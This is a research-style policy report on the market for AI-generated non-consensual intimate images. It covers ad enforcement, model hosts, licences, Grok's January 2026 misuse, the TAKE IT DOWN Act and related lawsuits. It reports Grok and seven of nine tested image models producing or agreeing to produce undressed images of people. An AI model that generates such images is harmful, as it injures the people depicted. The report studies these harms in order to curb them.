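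Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads in Indicator's 2026 sample, but an ad has often reached its audience by then. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports that the ads had reached 359,547 users in the European Union and the United Kingdom alone. While Meta was blocking one website's ads, the site's operator had already run 330 more through other pages. More than half of the 2026 sample (5,909 ads) promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Checking new ads against a list of known offenders is fairly simple, so missing these ads is harder to excuse than missing ads disguised in a new way.

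Some of the ads reached Meta through GatherOne, a Chinese business partner that places ads for other companies. A July report by the Tech Transparency Project, summarised by The Next Web (2026), tied 210 Facebook pages to GatherOne and found that 43 of them had run more than 7,600 ads for apps built to make non-consensual imagery. GatherOne said it would stop opening advertising accounts for nudify and face-swap services, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Action against a few large resellers could block many nudify developers if they need those resellers to advertise on Meta. But only about 40 of the ads in Indicator's 2026 sample seemed connected to GatherOne, so advertisers clearly have other ways to place them.

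The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) counted more than 300 such ads that year, most of them for AI apps. After WIRED inquired in the autumn, Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network's domains and blocked 209 apps from advertising. WIRED still found similar ads as it finished its investigation.

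Removing all of these ads would still leave other routes open, because the busiest nudify sites get most of their visits directly or from search engines. The Daily Herald reported that in a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else. That rate is so high that the sample may not be typical. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said many teenagers already know how to reach these services through messaging apps or the services' own websites.

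## Model hosts, licences and built-in safeguards

Most nudify apps and custom makers depend on image models that someone else built, so action against those models could affect many sellers at once. A model host can delete files from its site, but copies survive elsewhere. A developer can prohibit certain uses in a model's licence, but someone has to enforce it. A developer can also make a new model worse at producing sexual images before releasing it, though this does not change older models.

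### Civitai's removal of real people

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even if the content was innocent. It left the files available to their uploaders for a short period before removing them. A rule this broad is fairly easy to apply, because a moderator only has to decide whether the person is real, without having to predict how someone will use the file.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted almost 35,000, but they missed some models and people were still uploading more. So Civitai seems to have removed most of the likeness models it hosted.

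It is less clear how well Civitai has kept such models off the site since then. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2026 search that found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with names containing terms often associated with non-consensual imagery. Some of those terms are ordinary words, and the search didn't separate real people from invented ones, so it can't show how many likeness models had returned.

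### Copies on Hugging Face

Volunteers began copying Civitai's models earlier in May 2025, when the company indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules, and sped up once it announced the ban. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. The number of surviving copies is higher, because the reporter could count only those that matched the Zurich researchers' list, and many people had downloaded models to their own computers.

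Most of the copies had generic names, so Hugging Face could not find them by searching for celebrities' names. But the researchers' list included a digital fingerprint for each deleted file. Hugging Face could probably have found every exact copy by comparing these fingerprints with its own files, though not altered or retrained models.

Hugging Face's policy was also narrower than Civitai's. It banned sexual content "created without explicit consent", but had no explicit rule against likeness models. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified models that were plainly intended for making pornography of real women. Hugging Face removed some of them but left others up, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. One of the models had been on the site for almost five months, so it was uploaded before Civitai's ban and can't have been displaced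 by it.

A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found more than a dozen files, all from one user, for making fake nudes of political figures. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation were still there, although some or all of their content was gone. Neither investigation counted how many of the 5,000 copies remained, so the overall removal rate is unknown.

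The ban probably still made likeness models harder to get, because people could no longer search for them by name on one popular site and had to know about an outside index or ask other users. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of this material, "at least temporarily". That is plausible, especially for models of obscure people if nobody had saved copies, but there is no count of users who gave up.

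### The increase on 4chan

In the monthly chart by Medeiros and colleagues, mentions of LoRAs and other resources on 4chan rose in July and August 2025 and then fell back. The rise may reflect displacement from Civitai, but the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier baseline to compare it with.

The start date also affects the chart, because June has only 22 days of data. If users had mentioned resources at the same daily rate in both months, July's total would have been 41% higher than June's (31 ÷ 22 = 1.41). The paper does not say whether its monthly totals allow for this.

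Mentions can also increase when files become scarce, because a user who complains that a LoRA has disappeared adds to the count just as someone who shares one does. In July, one member wrote that people had to make new celebrity LoRAs privately because of Civitai's ban, and that he couldn't find any for two women. His post is evidence that users adapted to the ban and also that it caused a shortage.

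The data show that 4chan members kept sharing likeness models after the ban, and that some of them connected this to Civitai. This evidence doesn't establish that the ban caused the increase, or that the forum replaced what Civitai had deleted. The forum's regularly posted guides linked to 156 LoRAs, about 0.3% of the number deleted, though members shared others individually.

The decline after August is just as hard to interpret, because activity may have moved to places researchers could not see. Long-standing members wrote 8% of posts but made a third of the references to one encrypted messaging app. Some said they shared material there because they thought US law did not cover private groups. A better test would need daily counts of posts from before May 2025 and a comparison with talk about tools the ban did not affect, such as face-swap software.

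### Tools that run on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also lets people use models in a web browser, through pages called Spaces that other users create. When a model runs on the host's computers, someone can check each request and picture, whereas a host that only stores the model file can't see what people make with it after downloading it.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for explicit material, and none checked the user's prompt or photo. The researchers then tested nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces with one simple request each to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

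To learn what people wanted from such tools, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo (about 61% of all requests), and 6.7% targeted a minor, with some overlap between the two groups. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of all requests.

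The 73% may be too high, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they didn't present their Spaces as sexual. They didn't record accounts or devices, so a man who reworded his request ten times after seeing the error message would count as ten requests, while someone who wanted to remove a background may have gone to another tool after the first error. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the people in the photos were real. The experiment is still strong evidence of demand for free tools of this kind.

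Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. US Senator Maggie Hassan repeated both statements in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) and asked how many such tools the company had found and removed. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

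AI Forensics replied in an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that automatic detection of these Spaces is feasible. Both sides could be right, because scanning every picture from 1.5 million Spaces is a far larger job than finding and disabling the Spaces that can undress people. Hugging Face could also require a filter on any Space that edits photos of people.

### Whom a licence binds

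A licence gives legal permission to use a model and can set conditions. Stability AI released its early Stable Diffusion image models under a licence called OpenRAIL-M, which prohibits uses such as harassment and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions. In July 2025 the company also prohibited using its models to generate sexually explicit content. Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, limits a popular downloadable version to non-commercial use unless a business buys a separate licence.

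Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would drop Stability AI's core models from its image generator on 30 July, a day before Stability AI's new policy took effect. Users were frustrated, but Civitai had good reason to comply because it has a known address and investors, and it needs developers' permission to offer their models.

An anonymous user with a downloaded copy has much less to fear. To sue him, the developer would have to identify him, show that his picture came from its model, and prove that the licence applied to him. The lawsuit would probably cost far more than the developer could recover from someone making pictures at home. The woman in the picture has a stronger motive to sue, but she isn't a party to the licence and usually can't enforce it. The operator of a nudify site is more worth suing, though many operators hide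 their identity, as payment companies have found.

Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for downloadable models "effectively unenforceable". They examined ten popular open video models, five of which had licences that mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibits it in two sections, but that model still accounted for 46% of the search results for the ten models in three explicit Reddit communities, more than any other.

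Hosts can also remove a file for violating licence terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a Hugging Face co-founder removed one of these models because its political purpose violated the terms of separate software. He also cited Hugging Face's rule against impersonation without consent, which seems to cover many of the likeness models from Civitai. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Neither this case nor Civitai's involved a developer enforcing a licence against a seller of synthetic intimate imagery.

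### Leaving explicit images out of the training data

A developer can limit a model more directly by removing explicit pictures from its training data. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, released from August 2022, on loosely filtered images from the web. It supplied a separate filter for explicit output, but anyone who downloaded the model could turn the filter off. In November 2022 it released version 2.0, trained on data filtered to remove adult content.

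Kamachee and colleagues compared how many explicit and ordinary adaptations of each version people had published on Civitai. They report the number of explicit adaptations and the ratio of explicit to ordinary ones, so readers can calculate the number of ordinary ones.

| Version | Adult content in training data | Explicit adaptations | Ordinary adaptations (implied) | Explicit per ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
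| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Loosely filtered | 37,075 | About 75,700 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | Filtered out | 186 | About 930 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | About 27,600 | 0.69 |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer explicit adaptations than 1.x, but also about 80 times fewer ordinary ones, so most of the difference reflects how unpopular 2.x was for every purpose. The ratio of explicit to ordinary adaptations, a fairer measure, was 59% lower for 2.x.

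Filtering may also have caused some of the general unpopularity. Users complained on Reddit that version 2.0 was poor at producing explicit images, celebrities and artists' styles, and one said people had abandoned it because it couldn't make explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the figures for SDXL, the next major version, that Stability AI resumed training on explicit images after this backlash. The company did not disclose what it had done.

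The comparison doesn't show that filtering reduced the total amount of explicit material, because version 1.x remained available and people who disliked its successor could keep using it. The figures also include all explicit adaptations, even those for invented characters. The researchers assume that these figures are a reasonable guide to abuse of real people.

Users can also train a filtered model further to make explicit images, though this takes extra work and skill. Researchers are developing ways to make this harder. In one experiment cited by Kamachee and colleagues, a model resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images and could still learn from harmless ones.

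Few developers of open video models report using any of these methods. None of the ten in the study described suppressing explicit content after training, or releasing the model in stages to check for misuse first. Alibaba's report on its Wan model has one sentence on filtering explicit training data. Wan still accounted for 94% of the explicit videos in the study's Civitai searches, and 91% of the ordinary ones. The difference was larger on Reddit, where Wan accounted for 40% of explicit results and 16% of ordinary ones, but a footnote in the paper implies a smaller gap there.

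Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are useful even while unsafe models remain available, because added difficulty deters casual users. They cite research in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, whereas someone who can't use an image model themselves may pay for a nudify app. The app's operator needs only one capable model and can keep a copy indefinitely.

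Safeguards could still stop the fakes from improving. If all leading open models released from now on were poor at generating explicit images, nudify apps would have to rely on ageing models or pay for extensive retraining. But nearly all the leading developers would have to take part, since one new model that was good at explicit images could supply the whole trade.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok runs on servers controlled by its developer, xAI. The company can therefore change Grok's limits for every user at once, but this helps only if it chooses to do so. According to Kamachee and colleagues, xAI is almost the only developer of a leading closed video model that deliberately allows explicit content.

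In late December 2025, users began using Grok's image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of real people. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026 for an NBC News analysis cited by Kamachee and colleagues. At that rate, Grok would have taken less than six hours to match the number of videos on MrDeepFakes in late 2023, though a still picture takes far less work than a video. That hour was a peak, so multiplying the count by 24 would overstate a normal day's total. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "nude", and some of the people pictured may have consented.

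People were using Grok for this purpose well before January. Between June and November 2025, it accounted for 12.9% of AI model mentions in the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, slightly more than Stable Diffusion (11.7%). One member dismissed the new US law, saying Grok could still make celebrity deepfakes.

X limited some of the images after a public backlash, but NBC News reported at the time that Grok would still make them. WIRED counted 37 state attorneys general who had taken action against xAI by February, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*. Thirty-five of them had signed an open letter demanding stronger safeguards.

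When the Tech Transparency Project tested phone apps in April, Grok refused the testers' requests to undress a woman. This suggests xAI had blocked the simplest requests, though the testers didn't measure how often other wording would succeed. Repeating Oh's hourly count with the same method would show how far public output had fallen.

### Free tools and paid sellers

A free tool on a major social network could take business from paid sellers. Someone who wants one crude fake has little reason to buy credits if a chatbot will make it for free. The makers of custom videos and likeness models would lose less business, because they offer results that a quick edit can't match. A man who asks Grok for an image in a public post also risks the woman in it seeing his request, so he may prefer to pay for a private service.

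Free tools can also create customers for paid ones. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 paying customers of nudify sites switch to a free chatbot. A million other people also try the chatbot, and after its developer restricts it, 0.5% of them buy credits on the nudify sites. The sites lose 2,000 customers and gain 5,000. If fewer of the newcomers bought credits, the sites could lose customers overall, so a surge in free images could either help or hurt paid sellers.

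The available traffic figures don't show which happened. ISD's latest estimate for nudify sites covers the months around the surge on Grok but combines them into one average. Weekly visits to the same sites from November to April would be more useful. A fall in early January followed by a recovery after the restrictions would suggest that Grok had temporarily taken customers from these sites, while a rise above November's level would suggest that it had brought them new ones.

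Free platforms can also send customers to paid sellers more directly. Bouchaud and Semenzin found pages on Hugging Face where users compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the person's face. The researchers liken these pages to a shopping guide. Hugging Face could remove such pages more easily than it can judge an ambiguous model file, because the text makes their purpose clear.

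## The US removal law and the closure of the largest forum

Payment companies, app stores and model hosts have mostly acted against synthetic intimate imagery under their own rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives US prosecutors and regulators power to act. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, the forum MrDeepFakes closed a week later, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The ban on publishing such images took effect that day, but platforms had another year before they had to remove reported images within 48 hours.

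### What the Act makes a crime

By 2023, 48 states had laws against some form of intimate-image abuse. Since 2022, a federal law had also let people sue anyone who disclosed their intimate images without consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act added a federal crime that covers publishing or threatening to publish such images, whether real or fake.

To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that it appears to depict an identifiable person in a sexually explicit way, that she did not consent, and that the content is not a matter of public concern. They must also show that the publisher meant to harm her or that the posting did harm her, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Because actual harm is enough, a man who posts celebrity deepfakes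 can't escape conviction just by claiming to be a fan who meant no harm. The maximum sentence is two years.

Much of the trade takes place before anyone publishes anything. A man who orders a fake of a colleague and keeps it to himself commits no crime under the Act. Neither does the developer of the app he used, the maker of a LoRA, or the customer who posted the referral link. Prosecutors could try to charge some of these people as accomplices to a later posting, but they would have to prove that the accused intended to help with it. It is less clear whether a freelancer who sends a finished picture to a single buyer has "published" it.

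Many of the forum members Medeiros and colleagues studied knew about the new rules but were not worried about how the rules would affect making and sharing images.

### Prosecutions and seizures

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In September he was sentenced to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that sentence was probably for cyberstalking and producing obscene material involving children, which he had also admitted.

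In May 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting deepfakes since the Act became law. One allegedly published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, with millions of views. The other allegedly published about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, not all of them public figures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* does not allege that either man sold the images.

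A July review by Court Watch, which follows federal court filings, counted three successful prosecutions. Each involved a man who had targeted several women, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against someone who makes a few images of one classmate or former girlfriend. Investigators have less evidence in such cases and less reason to spend months on them, yet many nudify customers probably pay for images of this kind.

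Authorities also used the Act in June 2026 to seize CFAKE.com and a related domain, which had published hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos of famous women. Italian police had reported the site to US authorities, who shared evidence with France. French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The arrest may do more than the domain seizures to keep the site closed, because an operator who loses only a domain can reopen under another name.

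Three months later the Manhattan district attorney seized the domains of 12 websites that sold deepfakes. The deepfakes depicted 1,200 people, according to the office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). This case bears more directly on the paid trade, but it doesn't show what the federal Act can do, because a district attorney enforces state law. No study has yet measured whether the customers of any of these sites went elsewhere.

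### The 48-hour rule

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' material, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not apply to e-mail or internet access providers. The person depicted, or a representative, must send a signed request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and gives contact details. According to the National Law Review, the platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find known copies.

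A removal request covers only identical copies of an image, so a slightly different picture may need a new request. A LoRA is not an image, so the woman it was trained to depict probably can't use this process to make a model host remove it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. It opened a website for complaints on 19 May 2026, a week after its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). Platforms can face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), which also suggests giving each removal request a tracking number.

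The agency soon turned to the paid trade. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC sent warning letters to 12 sites, about one in 15 of the 181 that ISD had examined earlier that year. The FTC objected that the sites gave people no way to request removal, but said it had not formally determined that they had broken the law.

A nudify site might be able to satisfy that objection by adding a form for reporting images. It could then delete the images that women reported and keep producing new ones for its customers. If the site delivers an image privately to one customer, the woman shown in it may never hear of it and so cannot report it.

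The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act. In September it was still inviting complaints in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No published figures seem to exist on how many requests platforms have received since May, how quickly they respond or how much they remove, and the Act does not require platforms to report them. Faster removal would spare many women further harm even if supply stayed the same. To find out whether it also reduces supply, researchers would need to count new uploads as well as removals, because a maker can repost a deleted image in minutes.

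### The objection that platforms will remove too much

Critics think the removal duty will suppress lawful images. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Digital-rights advocates have also criticised the 48-hour limit, which leaves little time to investigate a disputed request.

The penalties encourage platforms to delete reported images. Suppose a moderator thinks there is only a 2% chance that an image is non-consensual. If the FTC penalised every violation at the maximum of $53,088, leaving the image up would have an expected cost of about $1,060. Removing it would cost almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Actual enforcement will be far less certain, but a platform with thousands of requests still has good reason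 to delete whatever it can't quickly check.

False removal requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act could hurt adult performers the most. A stalker or rival could falsely claim to be the woman in a performer's video and have it removed, which would cost the performer income. US copyright law gives uploaders a formal way to contest a removal, but the Act has no equivalent.

Supporters have tended to stress the Act's benefits instead of answering this objection directly. Thorn, for example, welcomed it for criminalising some nude images of minors that fall outside the legal definition of child pornography. That is a good argument for the criminal offence, but giving platforms a slower or more careful removal process would not weaken it.

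Leaving a fake nude online does more harm than removing a lawful picture by mistake. A platform can restore the picture after a few days, but strangers may copy the fake many times in that period, and nobody can recall the copies. The removal duty also covers only intimate images, so it threatens much less speech than a general removal law would. Still, a performer could lose lawful work permanently. Congress could reduce that risk by adding an appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests, while keeping the 48-hour limit for genuine ones.

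### How MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025. Its operators blamed the withdrawal of a service provider they did not name, so outsiders can't tell whether that company hosted the site, protected it from attacks or did something else, or whether another company could have taken over.

The timing suggests that the House vote influenced the provider, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that nobody has confirmed this. The Act was not yet law on 5 May, so the provider could at most have been reacting to the prospect of it. In 2025, CBC News and Bellingcat also published investigations that identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind the site, and the provider may simply have wanted to avoid the publicity.

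### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much deepfake activity other sites would have had without the House vote and the closure. The method relies on sections of the same site that the two events should not have affected.

The method combines these comparison sections into a weighted sum that follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the intervention. The estimated effect in week *t* is the gap between the two:

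Gap(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − [*w*₁*X*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*X*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ⱼ*X*ⱼ(*t*)]

Here *Y* is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each *X* is the number in a comparison section, and each *w* is that section's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers set them using only data from the weeks before the intervention.

In the invented example below, the best weights are two thirds for the first comparison section and one third for the second.

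| Week | Comparison section 1 | Comparison section 2 | Weighted sum | Deepfake section | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before) | 80 | 140 | 100 | 102 | +2 |
| 2 (before) | 90 | 150 | 110 | 108 | −2 |
| 3 (before) | 100 | 160 | 120 | 122 | +2 |
| 4 (before) | 110 | 170 | 130 | 128 | −2 |
| 5 (after) | 120 | 180 | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| 6 (after) | 129 | 192 | 150 | 180 | +30 |

The deepfake section grew from 128 posts to 180, but the comparison sections suggest it would have reached 150 anyway. After the intervention, it averaged 20 more posts a week than expected from that comparison.

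The researchers tested whether a gap could be due to chance by dividing the average squared gap after the intervention by the average squared gap before it. In the example, these are 500 and 4, so the ratio is 125. They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the intervention had affected it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of 50 sections, the p-value is 1 in 50, or 0.02. This method does not produce ordinary standard errors, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for its estimates.

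### What the study found

The study covered 48 weeks and treated the vote and the closure as one event. The researchers named 4chan but not the other two sites, to avoid sending them visitors.

Website A is a large forum with a section for deepfakes of well-known adults. Uploaders on Website B label their own posts, and the researchers followed three of those labels. On both sites, they counted new posts and contributors who had not posted in the previous two months. On 4chan, they counted every post on a board for adult requests. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts there and judged that 86.1% were requests for synthetic intimate imagery, mostly of private people such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

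| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank of ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
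| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap on Website A is about half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole study. On 4chan it is about a third, and for AI-generated posts on Website B it is about a tenth.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure redistributed activity instead of suppressing it. They point to a similar case from 2018, when Congress passed two laws against sex trafficking and two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks. Advertisements on sites outside US jurisdiction and visits to those sites rose significantly within months.

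### Weaknesses in the individual results

Website A has the clearest increase, but it began in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed, so the closure can't have started it. When the researchers moved the intervention date back to 16 March, the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635, so a break in March fits the data much better than one in late April.

They suggest that users may have anticipated the Act, or reacted to a British deadline on 16 March for websites to assess their risks under the Online Safety Act. Better tools are another possible cause. In February 2025, Alibaba released its Wan video model, which later dominated explicit AI video on Civitai. A new model would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison, so this method would count the increase as an effect of the vote and the closure. The same problem affects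 the "AI-generated" label on Website B, which also covers pictures of invented people.

Some of Website B's increase may also come from a change in labelling. The researchers acknowledge that uploaders may have started to avoid the "Celebrities" and "Fakes" labels. If uploaders labelled the same kind of material "AI-generated" instead, that category would grow without any increase in output. Posts labelled "Celebrities" did fall below the estimate, though not by a statistically significant amount.

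The 4chan result is the largest in absolute terms but the least certain. The test included only ten boards, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, which the paper counts as significant. The site was also offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, so its recovery coincided with the vote. Finally, the result mainly measures demand. Strangers rarely fulfilled image requests on another 4chan board, so a rise in requests may have produced few additional images.

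### Whether the activity moved

The study found no visible fall in activity on these three sites. The researchers did not match usernames or ask contributors where they had been before, so the study doesn't show whether people moved there from MrDeepFakes.

Website A gained too many contributors for the closure of MrDeepFakes to be the whole explanation. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560, but only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. The 2,560 could include some people twice, if they stopped posting for two months and came back, as well as MrDeepFakes members who had never uploaded a video there. Even so, many of the newcomers probably came from elsewhere or were new to deepfakes.

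The study does not subtract the posts lost when MrDeepFakes closed from the gains elsewhere, which is necessary to estimate the change in total supply. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts by late 2023, or about 160 a week since it opened. Website A and the "AI-generated" label on Website B together gained about 840 posts a week. The closure would have offset those gains only if MrDeepFakes had been getting more than five times its earlier weekly average in 2025.

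This comparison counts all posts equally, but a post on MrDeepFakes was usually a finished video, while one on Website A could be a single picture or a link to something made years ago. If one of the lost videos took as much work as six of the new posts, the sites' total output may have fallen. None of the study's measures would show whether buyers found a new place to order custom work.

The study also covers only three sites, which are a small part of the trade. The researchers chose sites that hosted this material and were still operating, so their results leave out any that closed or shrank. The study does not reflect Civitai's deletion of at least 50,000 likeness models in the same period. It also omits Telegram groups and private sales, which may have grown.

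The study also can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, because only a week passed between them. A future study could separate them if a comparable site closes when no new law is pending.

Its data end on 30 September 2025, before the first conviction under the Act and almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything. The results therefore cover reactions to the law when authorities had barely begun to enforce it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the sites were taking material down because of the law.

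The removal duty may affect the three sites differently. Website B appears to respond to complaints, and it keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. Website A has no removal process and seems to operate from abroad, so an FTC penalty might be hard to collect. 4chan explains how to submit a request under the Act, but its posts usually disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request, and other users may have saved the images by then. Repeating the study with data from before and after May 2026 would show whether activity fell on Website B and whether Website A gained from the decline.

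### New sellers on Fiverr

The timing casts doubt on Dawoud and colleagues' tentative suggestion that some MrDeepFakes sellers went to Fiverr instead of another forum. The first surge of new explicit sellers came in July, but a seller who lost his income in early May had little reason to wait that long to open a free account.

The numbers don't fit well either. If each of the 593 explicit gigs belonged to a different seller, about 440 of those sellers had joined Fiverr in 2025, but only about 228 people had answered requests on MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Unless MrDeepFakes had gained many more sellers by 2025, most of the new Fiverr sellers must have come from elsewhere. Many of them also offered something different, such as pictures of an invented woman for an OnlyFans account. Civitai's loss of card payments in May 2025 is another possible cause, since it gave people who made explicit images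 there a reason to look for customers on other sites.

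## Lawsuits and bans aimed at the tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who post fake nudes but not the businesses that sell them. Since 2024, a city, several legislatures and a few regulators have tried to act against those businesses directly, and sometimes against the companies that keep them running. One operator may serve thousands of customers, most of whom police will never identify. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a shift among US states, including Minnesota, Texas and California, from penalising individuals to restricting tools.

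### San Francisco's suit against the websites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. He relied on existing laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, the sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024 (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *San Francisco sues popular AI sites to “undress,” “nudify” women & girls*, 2024).

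Chiu did not know who owned many of the sites, so the San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named five companies and one man and left room for 50 unknown defendants. Fortune (2024) reported that the sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. An amended complaint in March 2025 added owners whom investigators had since identified, along with more websites.

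Briver, which allegedly ran two of the sites, was the first defendant to settle. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such websites. The payment was about six weeks' income if Briver's sites earned the average implied by Lakatos's estimate, but the company's actual income is not public. The ban probably matters more than the payment because it also covers any new site the company might open.

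San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reported that, as of June 2025, ten sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California". A site that goes offline loses all its customers, at least until it reopens, while one that only blocks Californians keeps those elsewhere. The office did not publish how many of the ten fell into each group, and some news coverage omitted the distinction. For example, Pena (2025), in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, reported that ten of the 16 sites had been shut down.

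By February 2026 the count had risen by only one, to 11, and Chiu still qualified this with "at least in California". Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reported that the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more. It was still trying to serve another.

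No one has published a count of visits to the sued sites before and after the lawsuit. ISD's later traffic estimates can't substitute for one, because its list of sites may be quite different. The sites' names were also redacted in the public complaint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The redaction avoided advertising the sites, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check which ones closed and which came back under new names. Chiu's office could settle the question by giving researchers the list and the date each site went down.

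### California's liability for helpers

Chiu's investigators found that some domain registrars and registries were willing to help take sites down. California's Assembly Bill 621 gives less willing companies a reason to help. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) presumes that the operator of a service whose "primary purpose" is to create sexual deepfakes knew the person depicted had not consented. The operator can rebut this only with that person's express written consent. Terms of service forbidding non-consensual images are no defence, so operators cannot rely on unchecked consent clauses like those Gibson and colleagues found on half of the sites they studied.

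The law also covers anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation and disclosure of such images. Proving what a company knew is difficult, so a victim or public prosecutor can send the company evidence that it is helping to keep a deepfake pornography service running. If the company has not taken "all necessary steps" to stop helping within 30 days, a court will presume that it broke the law.

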